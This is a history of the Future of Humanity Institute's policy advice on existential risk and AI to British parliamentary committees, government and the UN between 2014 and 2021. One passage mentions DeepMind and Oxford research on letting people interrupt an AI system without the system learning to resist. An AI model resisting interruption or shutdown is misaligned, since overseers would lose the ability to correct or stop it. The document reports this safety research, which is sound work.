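# The Future of Humanity Institute's policy work in Britain and abroad, 2013 to 2021

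## Why did a philosophy institute start advising the British government, and what did it say in 2014?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group in the philosophy faculty of the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Its researchers came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science and economics, and they studied humanity's long-term future. At first they worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving memory or thinking. By about 2010 they were moving on to global catastrophes and artificial intelligence (AI).

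Their central concept was existential risk. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defined this as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely, or that its potential for a desirable future will be permanently and drastically destroyed. The definition therefore covers both extinction and a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Global catastrophic risk is broader and covers any risk of severe worldwide harm, including harm from which humanity would recover.

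### From philosophy to policy

Some of the pressure to be useful came from the institute's main funder, the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary research school within the university. It supplied 60% of FHI's money between 2005 and 2016, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, who was an FHI researcher, warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He recalls that the school, under its director Ian Goldin, expected excellent research to also answer the question "so what?", meaning how the research could change anything. The school was glad to support policy work when there was an answer.

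Bostrom's 2013 article in *Global Policy* gave a reason for going to governments. Reducing existential risk is a global public good, because nobody can be excluded from the benefit and one person's gain leaves no less for others. A country that pays to reduce the risk therefore gets only a small part of the benefit, and most of the people who stand to gain have not been born. Economic theory predicts that markets will supply too little of such a good. Bostrom also warned that governments could use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or limits on civil liberties, which might increase risk overall.

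Contact with officials came partly through the Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the use of evidence and reasoning to do the most good. According to *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* (Grace 2014), the project had the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff in March 2014, some of them on FHI's payroll. Cotton-Barratt, its lead researcher, said the project had some access to "moderately senior" people in government and the civil service. He said its staff had shown a draft on technological risks to several policy people, one of whom asked for a stack of copies to hand out at the office. He also thought that outsiders would dismiss the project if it put too much emphasis on the very long run.

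The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who in 2014 was Sir Mark Walport, brings scientific advice to the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to the Government Office for Science's *GO-Science Annual Report 2013-14* (2014), Walport's office gave priority to questions where the stakes were large, where science made a real difference to the outcome and where nobody else could do the work. Select committees, which are outside government, are groups of members of the Commons or the Lords who take written submissions on a subject, question witnesses and publish a report. The government replies to the report but does not have to agree with it. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014), for example, Walport answered 75 questions about his office's year. FHI worked with the adviser's office before its researchers appeared before select committees.

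### One chapter of twelve

Walport chose innovation and risk as the subject of his first themed annual report. His officials were already concerned about excessive caution and had been asking whether European regulation left enough room for innovation. The report, *Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It*, came out on 19 November 2014 in two volumes. The short one appeared under Walport's name. Outside experts wrote the long one, the Government Office for Science's *Innovation* (2014), subtitled *Evidence and Case Studies*.

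The evidence volume has twelve chapters, and Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord wrote the tenth. The list of contributors places Beckstead at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Ord at the Oxford Martin School, although FHI announced both as its own researchers. The Oxford Martin School noted in its announcement that Goldin wrote another chapter, and this connection may help explain how two philosophers came to be in the book. A notice at the front disclaims government endorsement. Walport wrote in the foreword that the chapters gave their authors' personal views, but he credited them with helping to shape his conclusions.

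Beckstead and Ord (2014) opened *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* by praising technology. Over 150 years, British incomes had risen more than sevenfold and life expectancy had doubled from about 40 to 80, even after accounting for all the accidents and side effects. But they worried that the worst harms from technology might not have happened yet.

### Is human-made risk really the larger one?

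The chapter is about human-made dangers, and Beckstead and Ord justified that choice by arguing that natural ones are small. If every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids or supervolcanoes, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. At a risk of 1 in 500 per century, the chance of lasting that long is about 1.8%. Since humans did last that long, the true risk is probably lower.

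They ran the same sum for *Homo erectus*, an ancestor that survived for about 1.8 million years. At 1 in 5,000 per century, the chance of getting through 18,000 centuries is about 2.7%. Beckstead and Ord wrote that both results were below 2%, which is wrong for this one. The slip does no harm to the argument. (Adding the 200,000 human years to the 1.8 million makes 20,000 centuries and a result of 1.8%, so they may simply have used the wrong total.)

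A more serious difficulty is that nobody would be here to make the calculation if humanity had died out. Human survival is a biased sample, which makes the past look safer than it may have been. People at FHI knew this well, but Beckstead and Ord did not raise it. Sandberg describes a 2010 paper he wrote on the problem with Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Other mammals offer a better check, because people could ask the question even if those species had died out. Beckstead and Ord gave the median lifetime of a mammalian species as 2.2 million years. If the risk is constant, that means a chance of extinction of roughly 1 in 32,000 per century, so the claim that natural risk is low looks sound. In 2019, Ord, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall reached the same view using fossil evidence and taking account of the bias.

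Beckstead and Ord gave much less evidence that human-made risk is higher. They pointed out that nuclear weapons were the first technology able to kill most or all of the world's population, and quoted President Kennedy's later estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis had been "somewhere between one out of three and even". They therefore found it unclear whether humanity could get through 500 or 5,000 centuries without a catastrophe such as a nuclear war.

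That may well be true, but the comparison sets the natural risk of extinction against Kennedy's estimate of the chance of war. A fair comparison also requires the chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. If nuclear war had a 10% chance per century, for instance, one such war in fifty would have to be that bad for the existential risk to reach 1 in 500. Beckstead and Ord gave no such estimate, and Kennedy's figure was only his own impression of a single crisis.

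Bostrom had argued, more carefully, that humanity has a long record of surviving natural dangers but no comparable record with new, human-made ones, so the past gives little reassurance about them. This ignorance does not by itself show that human-made risk is larger than natural risk. That judgment has to depend on what one thinks of particular technologies. Still, the natural risk is so low that a fairly modest probability of a technological disaster would exceed it.

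Engineered pathogens were the first technology Beckstead and Ord discussed. In 2001 Australian researchers modifying mousepox accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60%, even among mice immune to the original virus. Other teams had made a strain of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, and scientists disagreed about whether the benefits of such work for vaccines and surveillance justified the danger. Beckstead and Ord feared that within a few decades a single undetected terrorist group might be able to build and release an engineered disease. They conceded that ordinary pandemics were the greater threat at the time.

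The chapter left geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate or other planetary systems, largely to an accompanying one-page case study by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh had earlier been FHI's administrator. Their main example was spraying sulphate particles into the high atmosphere to cool the planet. This might do a great deal of good, but it carried a small and hard-to-assess chance of disaster and could not be tried in one country alone. It might also be hard to stop, because temperatures could jump if the spraying suddenly ceased. Yet a single state, or even a rich individual, could in principle decide to start. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that geoengineering is easier to manage than AI or synthetic biology in one respect, because leaving it unused is a realistic option, while commercial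 incentives push the other two forward.

### What did AI researchers think?

For AI, the chapter relied on opinion from two sources that disagreed. In 2012 Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when there would be a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Twenty-nine replied. Their median estimates were a 10% chance of such a machine by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070.

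Müller and Bostrom also asked what it would mean for humanity. Beckstead and Ord reported the median answers as 20% for "extremely good", 40% for good on balance, 19% for neutral, 13% for bad on balance and 8% for "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". (Medians seldom add up to exactly 100, as these do, so the figures are perhaps averages.)

Beckstead and Ord gave four reasons not to take the numbers at face value. AI researchers are experts in building systems, and forecasting the effects on society is a different skill. Predictions about AI had a mixed record. The percentages expressed personal confidence, not an objective chance. And because 71 of the 100 people surveyed did not respond, those who did might not represent the field. Two further reasons for caution are that people who already worry about advanced AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and that FHI's director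 was one of the two people who ran the survey.

The other source was a meeting that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main learned society, held in February 2009. About 20 leading researchers attended, and one of three sub-groups looked at radical long-term outcomes. Its members were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", a runaway increase in machine capability, and of any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, but also wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems do.

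Beckstead and Ord called the panel's work valuable but doubted that it had reported the field's opinion accurately, since the survey pointed to wider concern and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had begun to speak of AI as a possible existential risk. They also criticised the panel for including no representatives of the people who were worried, giving no reasons for its scepticism, and attributing the concerns only to laypeople and science fiction writers.

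The complaint about missing reasons is the strongest of these, because an outsider cannot assess a view given without reasons. The appeal to the survey is weaker. Beckstead and Ord had just explained why its 29 replies might not represent the field, and the same caution applies when they use the replies to correct somebody else. Their conclusion depended very little on either source, and even a reader who sided entirely with the AAAI panel could have accepted it. They wrote that nobody could rule out a genuine risk while informed people disagreed, so the government should investigate further and include long-term AI risk in its horizon scanning, the systematic work of spotting future risks and opportunities early.

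### Why would governments neglect such a risk?

The chapter's political argument follows Bostrom's article closely. Safety from existential risk is a global public good, so even a large country acting for its own citizens has reason to spend too little on it, and for some threats a single country that refuses to cooperate could undo everyone else's efforts. Precautions against an unprecedented event are bound to be speculative, which makes them hard to agree on. The burden of regulation falls on a few regulators and companies, who will notice it, while the benefits are spread thinly, go mostly to future generations who cannot vote, and are invisible when all goes well.

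Beckstead and Ord also explained why ordinary regulation would struggle even if governments were willing to act. The technologies might advance suddenly and might be much harder to control than nuclear weapons. Regulators could not rely on the usual process of trial and error, because the first error could leave no chance to correct it. The stakes were also so large that even an extremely small probability of disaster carried an unacceptable expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability).

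A sceptical official would attack this last step, because if the loss is big enough, almost any imaginable disaster can justify almost any expense. Beckstead and Ord saw the problem and limited the duty to risks with "a sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility". They did not say where the baseline lies or who should set it, and in practice most of the dispute over AI was about those questions.

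Their requests were small compared with the stakes they described. They wanted governments to consider existential risks in horizon scanning, foresight programmes and risk assessments, and to support policy research. They went slightly further on pathogens, asking for intelligence work on misuse and for regulation that could adapt as the science changed. They proposed no new law, agency or budget.

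### The bolder brief of September 2014

FHI researchers did have more specific ideas, which they had published two months before in *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014). Beckstead and Ord wrote this brief with Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Niel Bowerman and William MacAskill. It was the finished version of the draft that Cotton-Barratt's contacts had seen in the spring. The chapter cites the brief in its first note and reuses several of its passages. The brief also covers distributed manufacturing, where the fear was that people might one day make weapons at home, beyond the reach of arms control.

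Its proposals include:

- an independent review of the risks, on the model of the Stern Review of the economics of climate change;
- a government contact point where scientists could report safety concerns anonymously;
- compulsory insurance against catastrophic accidents for institutes doing dangerous research;
- a central register of researchers in the most dangerous fields;
- a duty on companies that make DNA to order to screen orders and check their customers;
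- subsidies for safe virtual environments in which to develop and test AI.

The seven authors also estimated the annual cost of the risk. They took world output of $70 trillion a year and a discount rate of 3%, which makes all future output worth more than $2,000 trillion today. They assumed a 10% chance of a technological catastrophe over the century, or 0.1% a year, and supposed that it would destroy a tenth of this value. Multiplying the three gives an expected loss of $200 billion a year. The arithmetic is right, but the 10% comes from FHI's own poll of participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, and halving it would halve the expected loss. The estimate also covers the whole risk, and no measure would remove all of it, so a finance ministry could not tell from this figure what any one measure would be worth.

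The brief is less careful about AI than the chapter. It reports that "leading AI researchers" gave a 50% chance of general AI by 2050 and a 7% chance of an extremely bad outcome (8% in the chapter), but doesn't mention that there were 29 replies or include any of the four cautions. It is hard to know why the version for Walport was so much milder. Cotton-Barratt's worry about being dismissed may have contributed, as may the editing of a book on the benefits of innovation.

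### What did Walport take from the chapter?

Very little of Beckstead and Ord's chapter appears in the adviser's own conclusions. Walport and Craig (2014) cited it once in *Innovation*, the short volume that contains those conclusions. Claire Craig was the director of the Government Office for Science. The citation comes in a paragraph that begins by warning readers against the "Pandora's box" argument that a new technology may set off unforeseen consequences and so endanger the human race. Walport and Craig then credited Beckstead and Ord with describing the challenges of a "very narrow class of risk", and agreed that in such cases "we must constantly scan the horizon". They immediately added that Pandora's box had been open since the earliest humans discovered fire.

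The remark about fire is an argument against stopping technology, which Beckstead and Ord did not want to do. It does not address their claim that the possible damage has been of a different order since 1945. But they did disagree with Walport and Craig, who insisted that a technology can only be discussed sensibly one use at a time, and that the consequences of doing nothing must count equally. The September brief had recommended dealing with unprecedented risks as a class.

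None of the calls for action that Walport and Craig highlighted concerns existential risk, and they did not mention AI. They wanted to develop the National Risk Register, the government's public list of possible civil emergencies, and the brief had asked for risk registers to include unprecedented technological risks. But they wanted it to guide spending on infrastructure and resilience, and their main example was floods. They also used geoengineering as an example of decisions that need international agreement. This matches the case study by Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, but Walport and Craig did not cite them, and the example was common enough by 2014 that they could have found it elsewhere.

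Walport and Craig clearly agreed with the chapter only on horizon scanning, which the government was already doing. The Government Office for Science had merged its own horizon-scanning centre with the Cabinet Office's team after a review by the official Jon Day, and the joint programme was at work before the chapter appeared. The office had also already overseen an expert review of high-impact, low-probability risks, which it lists in its *Research at GO-Science*. So the chapter was asking for an existing programme to look further ahead, and Walport and Craig did not instruct it to do so. Two days after the report was published, the Royal Society of Biology's *Innovation and GM* (2014) summarised it for biologists and, on existential risk, picked out the warning about Pandora's box.

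## What did FHI tell Parliament about artificial intelligence, and what did the committees do with it?

After the 2014 chapter, FHI took part in two parliamentary inquiries into AI. The Commons Science and Technology Committee held the first in 2016. On 29 June 2017, the House of Lords appointed a committee solely to examine AI, and it reported in April 2018.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee took up the subject because it had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy and the government could not produce one, according to the committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The committee invited evidence on jobs, economic opportunities, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. It received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses.

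### A commission like Warnock's

Three of the submissions came from FHI and its associates. FHI wrote one jointly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The Global Priorities Project sent another on its own. Owen Cotton-Barratt, by then a research fellow at FHI, sent the third under his own name.

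The joint submission proposed a "Warnock-Style" commission on AI. In the early 1980s the philosopher Mary Warnock had led an official inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and Parliament later based a licensing system on its work. But doctors were already performing IVF when Warnock's inquiry began, whereas the AI systems that most worried FHI did not exist.

The Oxford Martin School (2016) described FHI's evidence more broadly. FHI wanted the government to take a global view of AI, and regulatory bodies in industry and government to ensure safe development. It also wanted a standing body of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry representatives and ministries. A Warnock inquiry, by contrast, reports once and dissolves. The list of members closely matches one in Cotton-Barratt's submission, so the idea may have been his.

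### Cotton-Barratt's evidence, 24 May 2016

Cotton-Barratt appeared with Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against harmful weapons. MPs had just asked the previous panel about *The Terminator*, and the chair, Nicola Blackwood, drew the discussion back from "the apocalyptic abyss", according to UK Parliament's transcript.

She asked how close general-purpose intelligent machines were. Cotton-Barratt said that nobody could be confident, but that across several surveys the average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists, but thought that they knew the technology better than outsiders. He did not name the surveys or mention that few people had answered some of them, such as Bostrom's poll with Müller. Blackwood then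 turned to Moyes and put the chance of such a machine in the 2020s at 10%, without mentioning that this was an average of opinions.

He advised legislators not to try to write definitive answers to the long-term questions, because it was too early. But since rules tend to stick once made, he said the rules they were making for current systems should still work if those systems improved radically. This advice is sensible but hard to apply without an example, and he came closest to giving one when discussing weapons. He said that letting machines decide to take lives might look beneficial in the short term, but that in the long term it might be better to stop short of allowing it, though he was not sure.

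Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked Cotton-Barratt how anyone could hold a system to account without knowing how it reached its conclusions. Cotton-Barratt called this "a real obstacle" and distinguished between who can understand the system (its programmers, its users or the whole public) and how much detail of its reasoning they can follow. Stringer asked whether a lack of transparency would limit the use of learning machines in surgery. Cotton-Barratt said "It could", which Stringer called a political answer. Cotton-Barratt then said that patients might accept an opaque machine if the statistics showed it to be safer, but that this would have a drawback, and that perhaps others should be unhappy with the trade-off.

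Blackwood suggested that most people would never understand the algorithms but might trust an independent check on what a system had learned. Cotton-Barratt agreed, and said there was little such research mostly because so few people were doing it. He conceded that for most technologies this kind of research would be too early, since researchers learn more once they have a working machine to study. He made an exception for AI only because its effects might be so extreme. An MP who doubted that premise therefore had little reason to pay for the research yet.

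Cotton-Barratt also thought that a person should be "meaningfully in the loop" whenever a decision was important enough, even if machines handled small matters alone. Chris Green, a Conservative, asked how to align a machine's values with human morality. This is the problem of alignment, or making AI systems act in accordance with human interests. Cotton-Barratt said that researchers were still deciding how to divide it into manageable questions. He said that reasonable people disagreed about whether it would be easy or hard, so the government should not assume that it was easy, and could support academic research or commission its own studies.

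He did not mention extinction. When Blackwood quoted Stephen Hawking's remark that AI might be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, he explained the reasoning behind it and added that the result might also be "somewhere in the middle".

Matt Warman, another Conservative, asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, besides the one the government was planning for data science. Cotton-Barratt replied that data science was probably about the right level for the time being, and that the question might need revisiting in a few years. His answer does not fit well with FHI's written evidence, in which it had just told the same committee that AI deserved a commission.

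### What the MPs used

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report, published on 12 October 2016, cited Cotton-Barratt on transparency, on patient data, on who should help to govern AI and on AlphaGo, the program from Google's London company DeepMind that had beaten a champion at the board game Go. It also cited the joint submission.

Cotton-Barratt's influence is clearest in the MPs' praise of Britain. He had told them that Britain was "world-leading" in studying the long-term effects of AI and had the "intellectual leadership". He named FHI, its Cambridge counterpart and a new centre in which both universities would take part, and said he knew of no other academic centres doing this work. The MPs quoted him, and stated as their own conclusion that Britain was "world-leading" in considering the implications of AI and could provide "global intellectual leadership". They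 cited a submission from two computing bodies in support, but the wording came from Cotton-Barratt, who was describing his own field and employer.

Their main recommendation on ethics was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, engineers, and representatives of industry, charities and the public. It would set principles for developing AI and advise the government on any regulation "required on limits to its progression". This was close to what FHI had asked for in writing and went further than Cotton-Barratt's answer to Warman.

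FHI cannot take sole credit for it. Future Advocacy, a campaign group, had also proposed a commission on Warnock's model. Nesta, an innovation foundation, wanted a "Machine Intelligence Commission" with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, and Dave Coplin of Microsoft had urged the committee to bring industry, government, charities and users together. The MPs also shared Cotton-Barratt's view that it was too soon to regulate the whole sector. But the trade body techUK and the roboticist Rob Buckingham had warned them against regulating too early for a quite different reason, that it might hold back innovation.

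The MPs gave the long-term risk very little space. They noted that general AI did not exist and that people disputed when, or whether, it could arrive. They then quoted Hawking and three colleagues, who had written that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever", and moved on to robotics without giving an opinion. Later the MPs mentioned work by DeepMind and Oxford academics on a way for people to interrupt an AI system without the system learning to resist. Stuart Armstrong of FHI was the Oxford co-author, though the MPs did not name him. Their closing list of ethical issues included safety and verification but not alignment, and they did not recommend the research funding that Cotton-Barratt had requested.

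According to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, the committee published a letter from the Turing Institute about the proposed Commission on Artificial Intelligence in November, and the government's reply on 16 January 2017. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed ministers' signal that they would draw on expertise to find the best principles and soundest regulation. No such commission was set up at the Turing Institute.

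### A meeting on the long-term risk

Two all-party parliamentary groups, one for future generations and one for AI, met jointly on the evening of 19 July 2017 to discuss FHI's main concern, how to make AI safe for humans. Such groups are informal associations of MPs and peers with no official standing, and the government does not have to answer them. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* lists four speakers: Bostrom; Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre; Edward Felten, a former technology adviser in the Obama White House; and Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath. The astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, chaired the meeting.

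Bryson, who spoke to the parliamentarians just before Bostrom that evening, was not persuaded by his talk. Bryson (2018) wrote that two things in it needed correcting, and that she would have corrected them if she had spoken after him.

At least two members of the new Lords committee had connections to the argument before they took any evidence. Lord Clement-Jones, its chairman, also co-chaired the AI group, and Viscount Ridley had debated Bostrom in Mexico the year before.

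### Bostrom before the Lords

FHI also sent written evidence to the Lords. Ridley read out part of it, in which FHI suggested that the government begin with "a commitment to fostering AI research and development for the common good", which would signal British leadership in AI governance. According to *Artificial Intelligence?*, a commentary from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, FHI also explicitly addressed long-term safety in the submission and offered to help with policy.

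Bostrom was one of three witnesses at the first public session on 10 October 2017. The others were Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who was finishing a review of AI for the government, and Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford. According to the UK Parliament's transcript, Bostrom talked mostly about the next ten years because Clement-Jones had asked about that period. He expected better search engines and advertising, perhaps self-driving cars, and more effective surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hall remarked that most of his examples were "pretty negative".

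Bostrom said that machines were good at recognising patterns but had very limited ability to reason, use common sense or understand language. He called it an open question how far that would change in a decade. The sociologist Lord Giddens doubted that AI could ever master meaning, because he thought that required living in the world and knowing human society. Bostrom answered that older programs had manipulated a symbol for "apple" without being able to recognise one, while newer programs learned from pictures and could in principle connect the symbol to real apples. This answers half of the objection, but does not explain how a machine would come to know human society.

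Bostrom disagreed with Hall and Wooldridge about jobs, at least in emphasis. Hall was thinking about truck drivers, and Wooldridge expected driverless cars to be normal within 20 years. Bostrom thought offshoring and online retail might displace more workers than AI over ten years, and he preferred a general labour-market policy to one aimed at AI.

Bostrom pointed to Canada's funding for AI. The Canadian government had put C$125 million into a national AI strategy, and a month later the new Vector Institute announced another C$170 million from the federal and Ontario governments and some 30 industrial partners. Large technology companies could offer a senior academic half a million dollars a year. Bostrom thought that, apart from DeepMind, Britain risked losing its lead unless it made AI a national priority. Hall later replied that spending money wisely matters more than having the most.

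Ridley, citing Warnock, asked whether Britain could do for AI what it had done for reproductive medicine, by settling the ethics early and inviting researchers to work there. Bostrom replied "Not exactly", arguing that nobody could work out all the ethics of AI and put them in place. This was surprising, because a year earlier FHI had asked the Commons for a commission on that model. The two positions are compatible, since a commission need not settle everything, but Bostrom did not recommend one in his answer.

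He wanted Britain to "occupy the moral high ground" instead. He argued that many of the best researchers wanted to work for responsible employers, so a country known for doing AI safely and ethically would attract them and make faster technical progress. He half-jokingly declared a conflict of interest, since his own institute was part of the British strength he was describing. He was presenting ethics as a competitive advantage, which suited a committee interested in national success. This fits less well with his other request, that countries commit early to AI benefiting all humanity and not "one corporation or even one nation", because no country would gain an edge from a commitment that every country made.

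That request was also the closest Bostrom came to the subject for which he was best known. He referred to "more radical visions of what will happen if one really succeeds" and to a coming "machine intelligence era", but said nothing about humanity losing control of AI or dying out. This was partly because the session was short, the witnesses had seen the questions beforehand, and no peer asked about catastrophe. But Clement-Jones did ask about the biggest risks, and at the end he asked each witness for the most important thing to do. Bostrom's last answer was about Canada, government data, technical expertise in the public sector, and moral leadership. FHI's written submission explained its concerns much more fully than his testimony did.

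### The case against worrying

Wooldridge had written to the committee that there had been essentially no progress towards general AI. In person he said this claim was possibly provocative but defended it, arguing that all the real advances of the past decade were on narrow tasks for which people could supply huge numbers of examples. He said general AI was "not in sight at the moment", though not impossible.

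Wooldridge had worked in the field for 25 years, and Bostrom did not contradict him. They also disagreed less than it sounds, because Wooldridge used "general AI" to mean conscious, self-aware machines, while Cotton-Barratt had spoken to the MPs about machines that reach human level in almost all domains. Such a machine might do enormous good or harm without being conscious. Wooldridge's point about narrow tasks is a reason to doubt that such a machine will come soon, but not a reason to put off research until it does.

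Wallace (2017), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of data, told the peers in *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords* that there was little to no evidence for "hyperbolic fears" about AI, among which he counted mass unemployment, loss of privacy, bias and human extinction. He should not have grouped these together, because there was certainly evidence of bias: the MPs had already described a Google app that labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. He had a better point about extinction, since FHI was relying on argument and expert opinion and had no record of such events. But nobody could have such a record for an unprecedented danger, so its absence is weak evidence of safety, though it does make it very hard to say how much a government should spend on the risk.

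### The Lords report and the government's answer

The Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* on 16 April 2018. It concluded that Britain could best become a world leader by putting ethics at the centre of AI, according to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018). Clement-Jones said Britain had a unique opportunity to shape AI "for the public's benefit" and to lead other countries in its ethical development.

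This closely resembles the common-good commitment in FHI's evidence and Bostrom's moral high ground, but others had said similar things, so FHI was probably one influence among several. The Commons had recommended intellectual leadership eighteen months before, and the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, told the Lords that Britain had much to offer as a leader on data protection in new technologies. The Cambridge centre had also sent evidence, and Beard (2017), in *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, urged the peers to care about how the benefits of AI were distributed as well as how large they were.

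The long-term danger of AI got less attention than FHI's supporters wanted. The Entrepreneurs Network argued that Bostrom's ideas deserved serious attention and urged the peers to accept his institute's offer of help. It conceded that he had not gone into the risks when he appeared before them.

Ministers replied in June. In their covering letter, Gyimah and James (2018) said they were reassured that the committee's findings agreed with the government's existing work and with Hall's review with Jérôme Pesenti. They accepted the need for frameworks to ensure AI was delivered "responsibly and safely", but did not mention FHI or long-term risk. WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) called the full response broadly supportive and said it relied on three new bodies: an advisory AI Council, a government Office for Artificial Intelligence, and a centre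 for data ethics and innovation.

The ethics centre did some of what FHI and the MPs had wanted from a commission. But Hall had reminded the Lords in October 2017 that the Conservative manifesto already promised a data ethics commission, and that the Royal Society had recommended a body to oversee the use of data. When the Lords debated their report on 19 November 2018, the minister began with the Hall–Pesenti review and went on to the industrial strategy, the committee's report and the new council, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) records. Of the three experts who had opened the inquiry, ministers cited only Hall's advice as a basis for policy.

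## What did FHI advise the United Nations, other governments and Britain about global catastrophes?

Besides AI, FHI's researchers advised officials on pandemics, geoengineering and the more general problem of preparing for a disaster that has never happened. Some of this advice went to the United Nations (UN) and foreign governments, but most went to the British government after Covid-19 had shown how badly such preparation could fail.

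### New York and Finland

On 7 October 2015, Bostrom spoke about international security and AI at a side event during the UN General Assembly's 70th session. Georgia's mission to the UN organised the event, which diplomats could attend, with UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute. The physicist Max Tegmark also spoke. Sandberg recalls that Bostrom was invited to address "the UN 70th General Assembly", but the event was not a sitting of the Assembly and led to no vote. UNICRI remained interested in AI and later opened a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague.

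FHI joined a workshop that the Global Priorities Project held with Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. The workshop led to the report *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (2017), written by six people, including Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. It made three recommendations. The first was that countries should agree on how to govern research into geoengineering, because rules would be harder to negotiate once one country had started alone. The second was that they should plan and rehearse together for a severe engineered pandemic, which could be much worse than the natural outbreaks they were used to. The third was to build diplomatic support for reducing existential risk in general, which Bostrom had described as a global public good.

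The geoengineering proposal made little progress. In March 2019 Switzerland and several other countries asked the UN Environment Assembly to commission an assessment of the technology and its governance, but they withdrew the request when members could not agree. A Finnish ministry helped to run the workshop, but this does not show that it adopted the workshop's conclusions, and Sandberg mentions no Finnish decision that resulted.

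### The pandemic and the UN

FHI's biosafety team noticed the coronavirus outbreak in early 2020 and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project. Sandberg says it provided tailored analysis to officials from several governments and had 10,000 users a day, but he does not name the governments or describe what they did with the analysis. Several of the project's members worked on a study in *Science* by Jan Brauner, Sören Mindermann, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who compared the measures that 41 countries took in the first wave. They found that closing schools and universities, or limiting gatherings to ten people, reduced transmission considerably, while adding a stay-at-home order had a fairly small further effect.

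Ord's book *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, two weeks before Britain's lockdown, put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. The UN Development Programme included a short essay by him in its 2020 Human Development Report. The essay repeated the 2014 chapter's argument that human-made risks now exceed natural ones. Like the chapter, it was a signed contribution to someone else's report, so it does not show that the UN agreed.

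According to Sandberg, Ord also advised the office of the UN Secretary-General on existential risk and future generations. In September 2021 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, which called for work to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. Guterres also proposed a regular report on global risks, an emergency platform for major crises, and a special envoy and a declaration for future generations. The report's language on existential risk is close to FHI's, and Ord may well have contributed to it. The proposals on future generations have an older history, as UN officials had been discussing a high commissioner for future generations since about 2012. Member states adopted a non-binding Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, which only took note of Guterres's proposal for an envoy.

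Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, borrowed a metaphor from Ord in a speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2021, comparing humanity to a teenager and quoting his line that "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". But the speech was about climate change, ahead of the Glasgow summit, and did not reflect Ord's priorities. Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000, against 1 in 10 for AI.

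### What had gone wrong before Covid-19?

FHI's biosecurity researchers offered Parliament advice before the pandemic. *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons*, by Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues, responded to an inquiry by the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which is made up of MPs and peers. The committee had announced the inquiry in July 2019, but that year's general election delayed the hearings.

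Gregory Lewis of FHI sent Parliament evidence in a personal capacity on 22 June 2020, published as *Written evidence submitted by Gregory Lewis*. He pointed out that the National Risk Register had put the deaths from a new infectious disease, other than pandemic influenza, at up to 100. Covid-19 had already killed more than 42,000 people in Britain. Lewis thought 100 was a reasonable guess for a typical outbreak, since Zika, Ebola and SARS had done little harm in Britain. But the worst outbreaks can be hundreds or thousands of times worse than typical ones, so most of the danger comes from rare events that an estimate of the typical case leaves out. He added that this was clear without hindsight, because HIV had once been a new disease too and was still killing more than 100 people a year in the UK.

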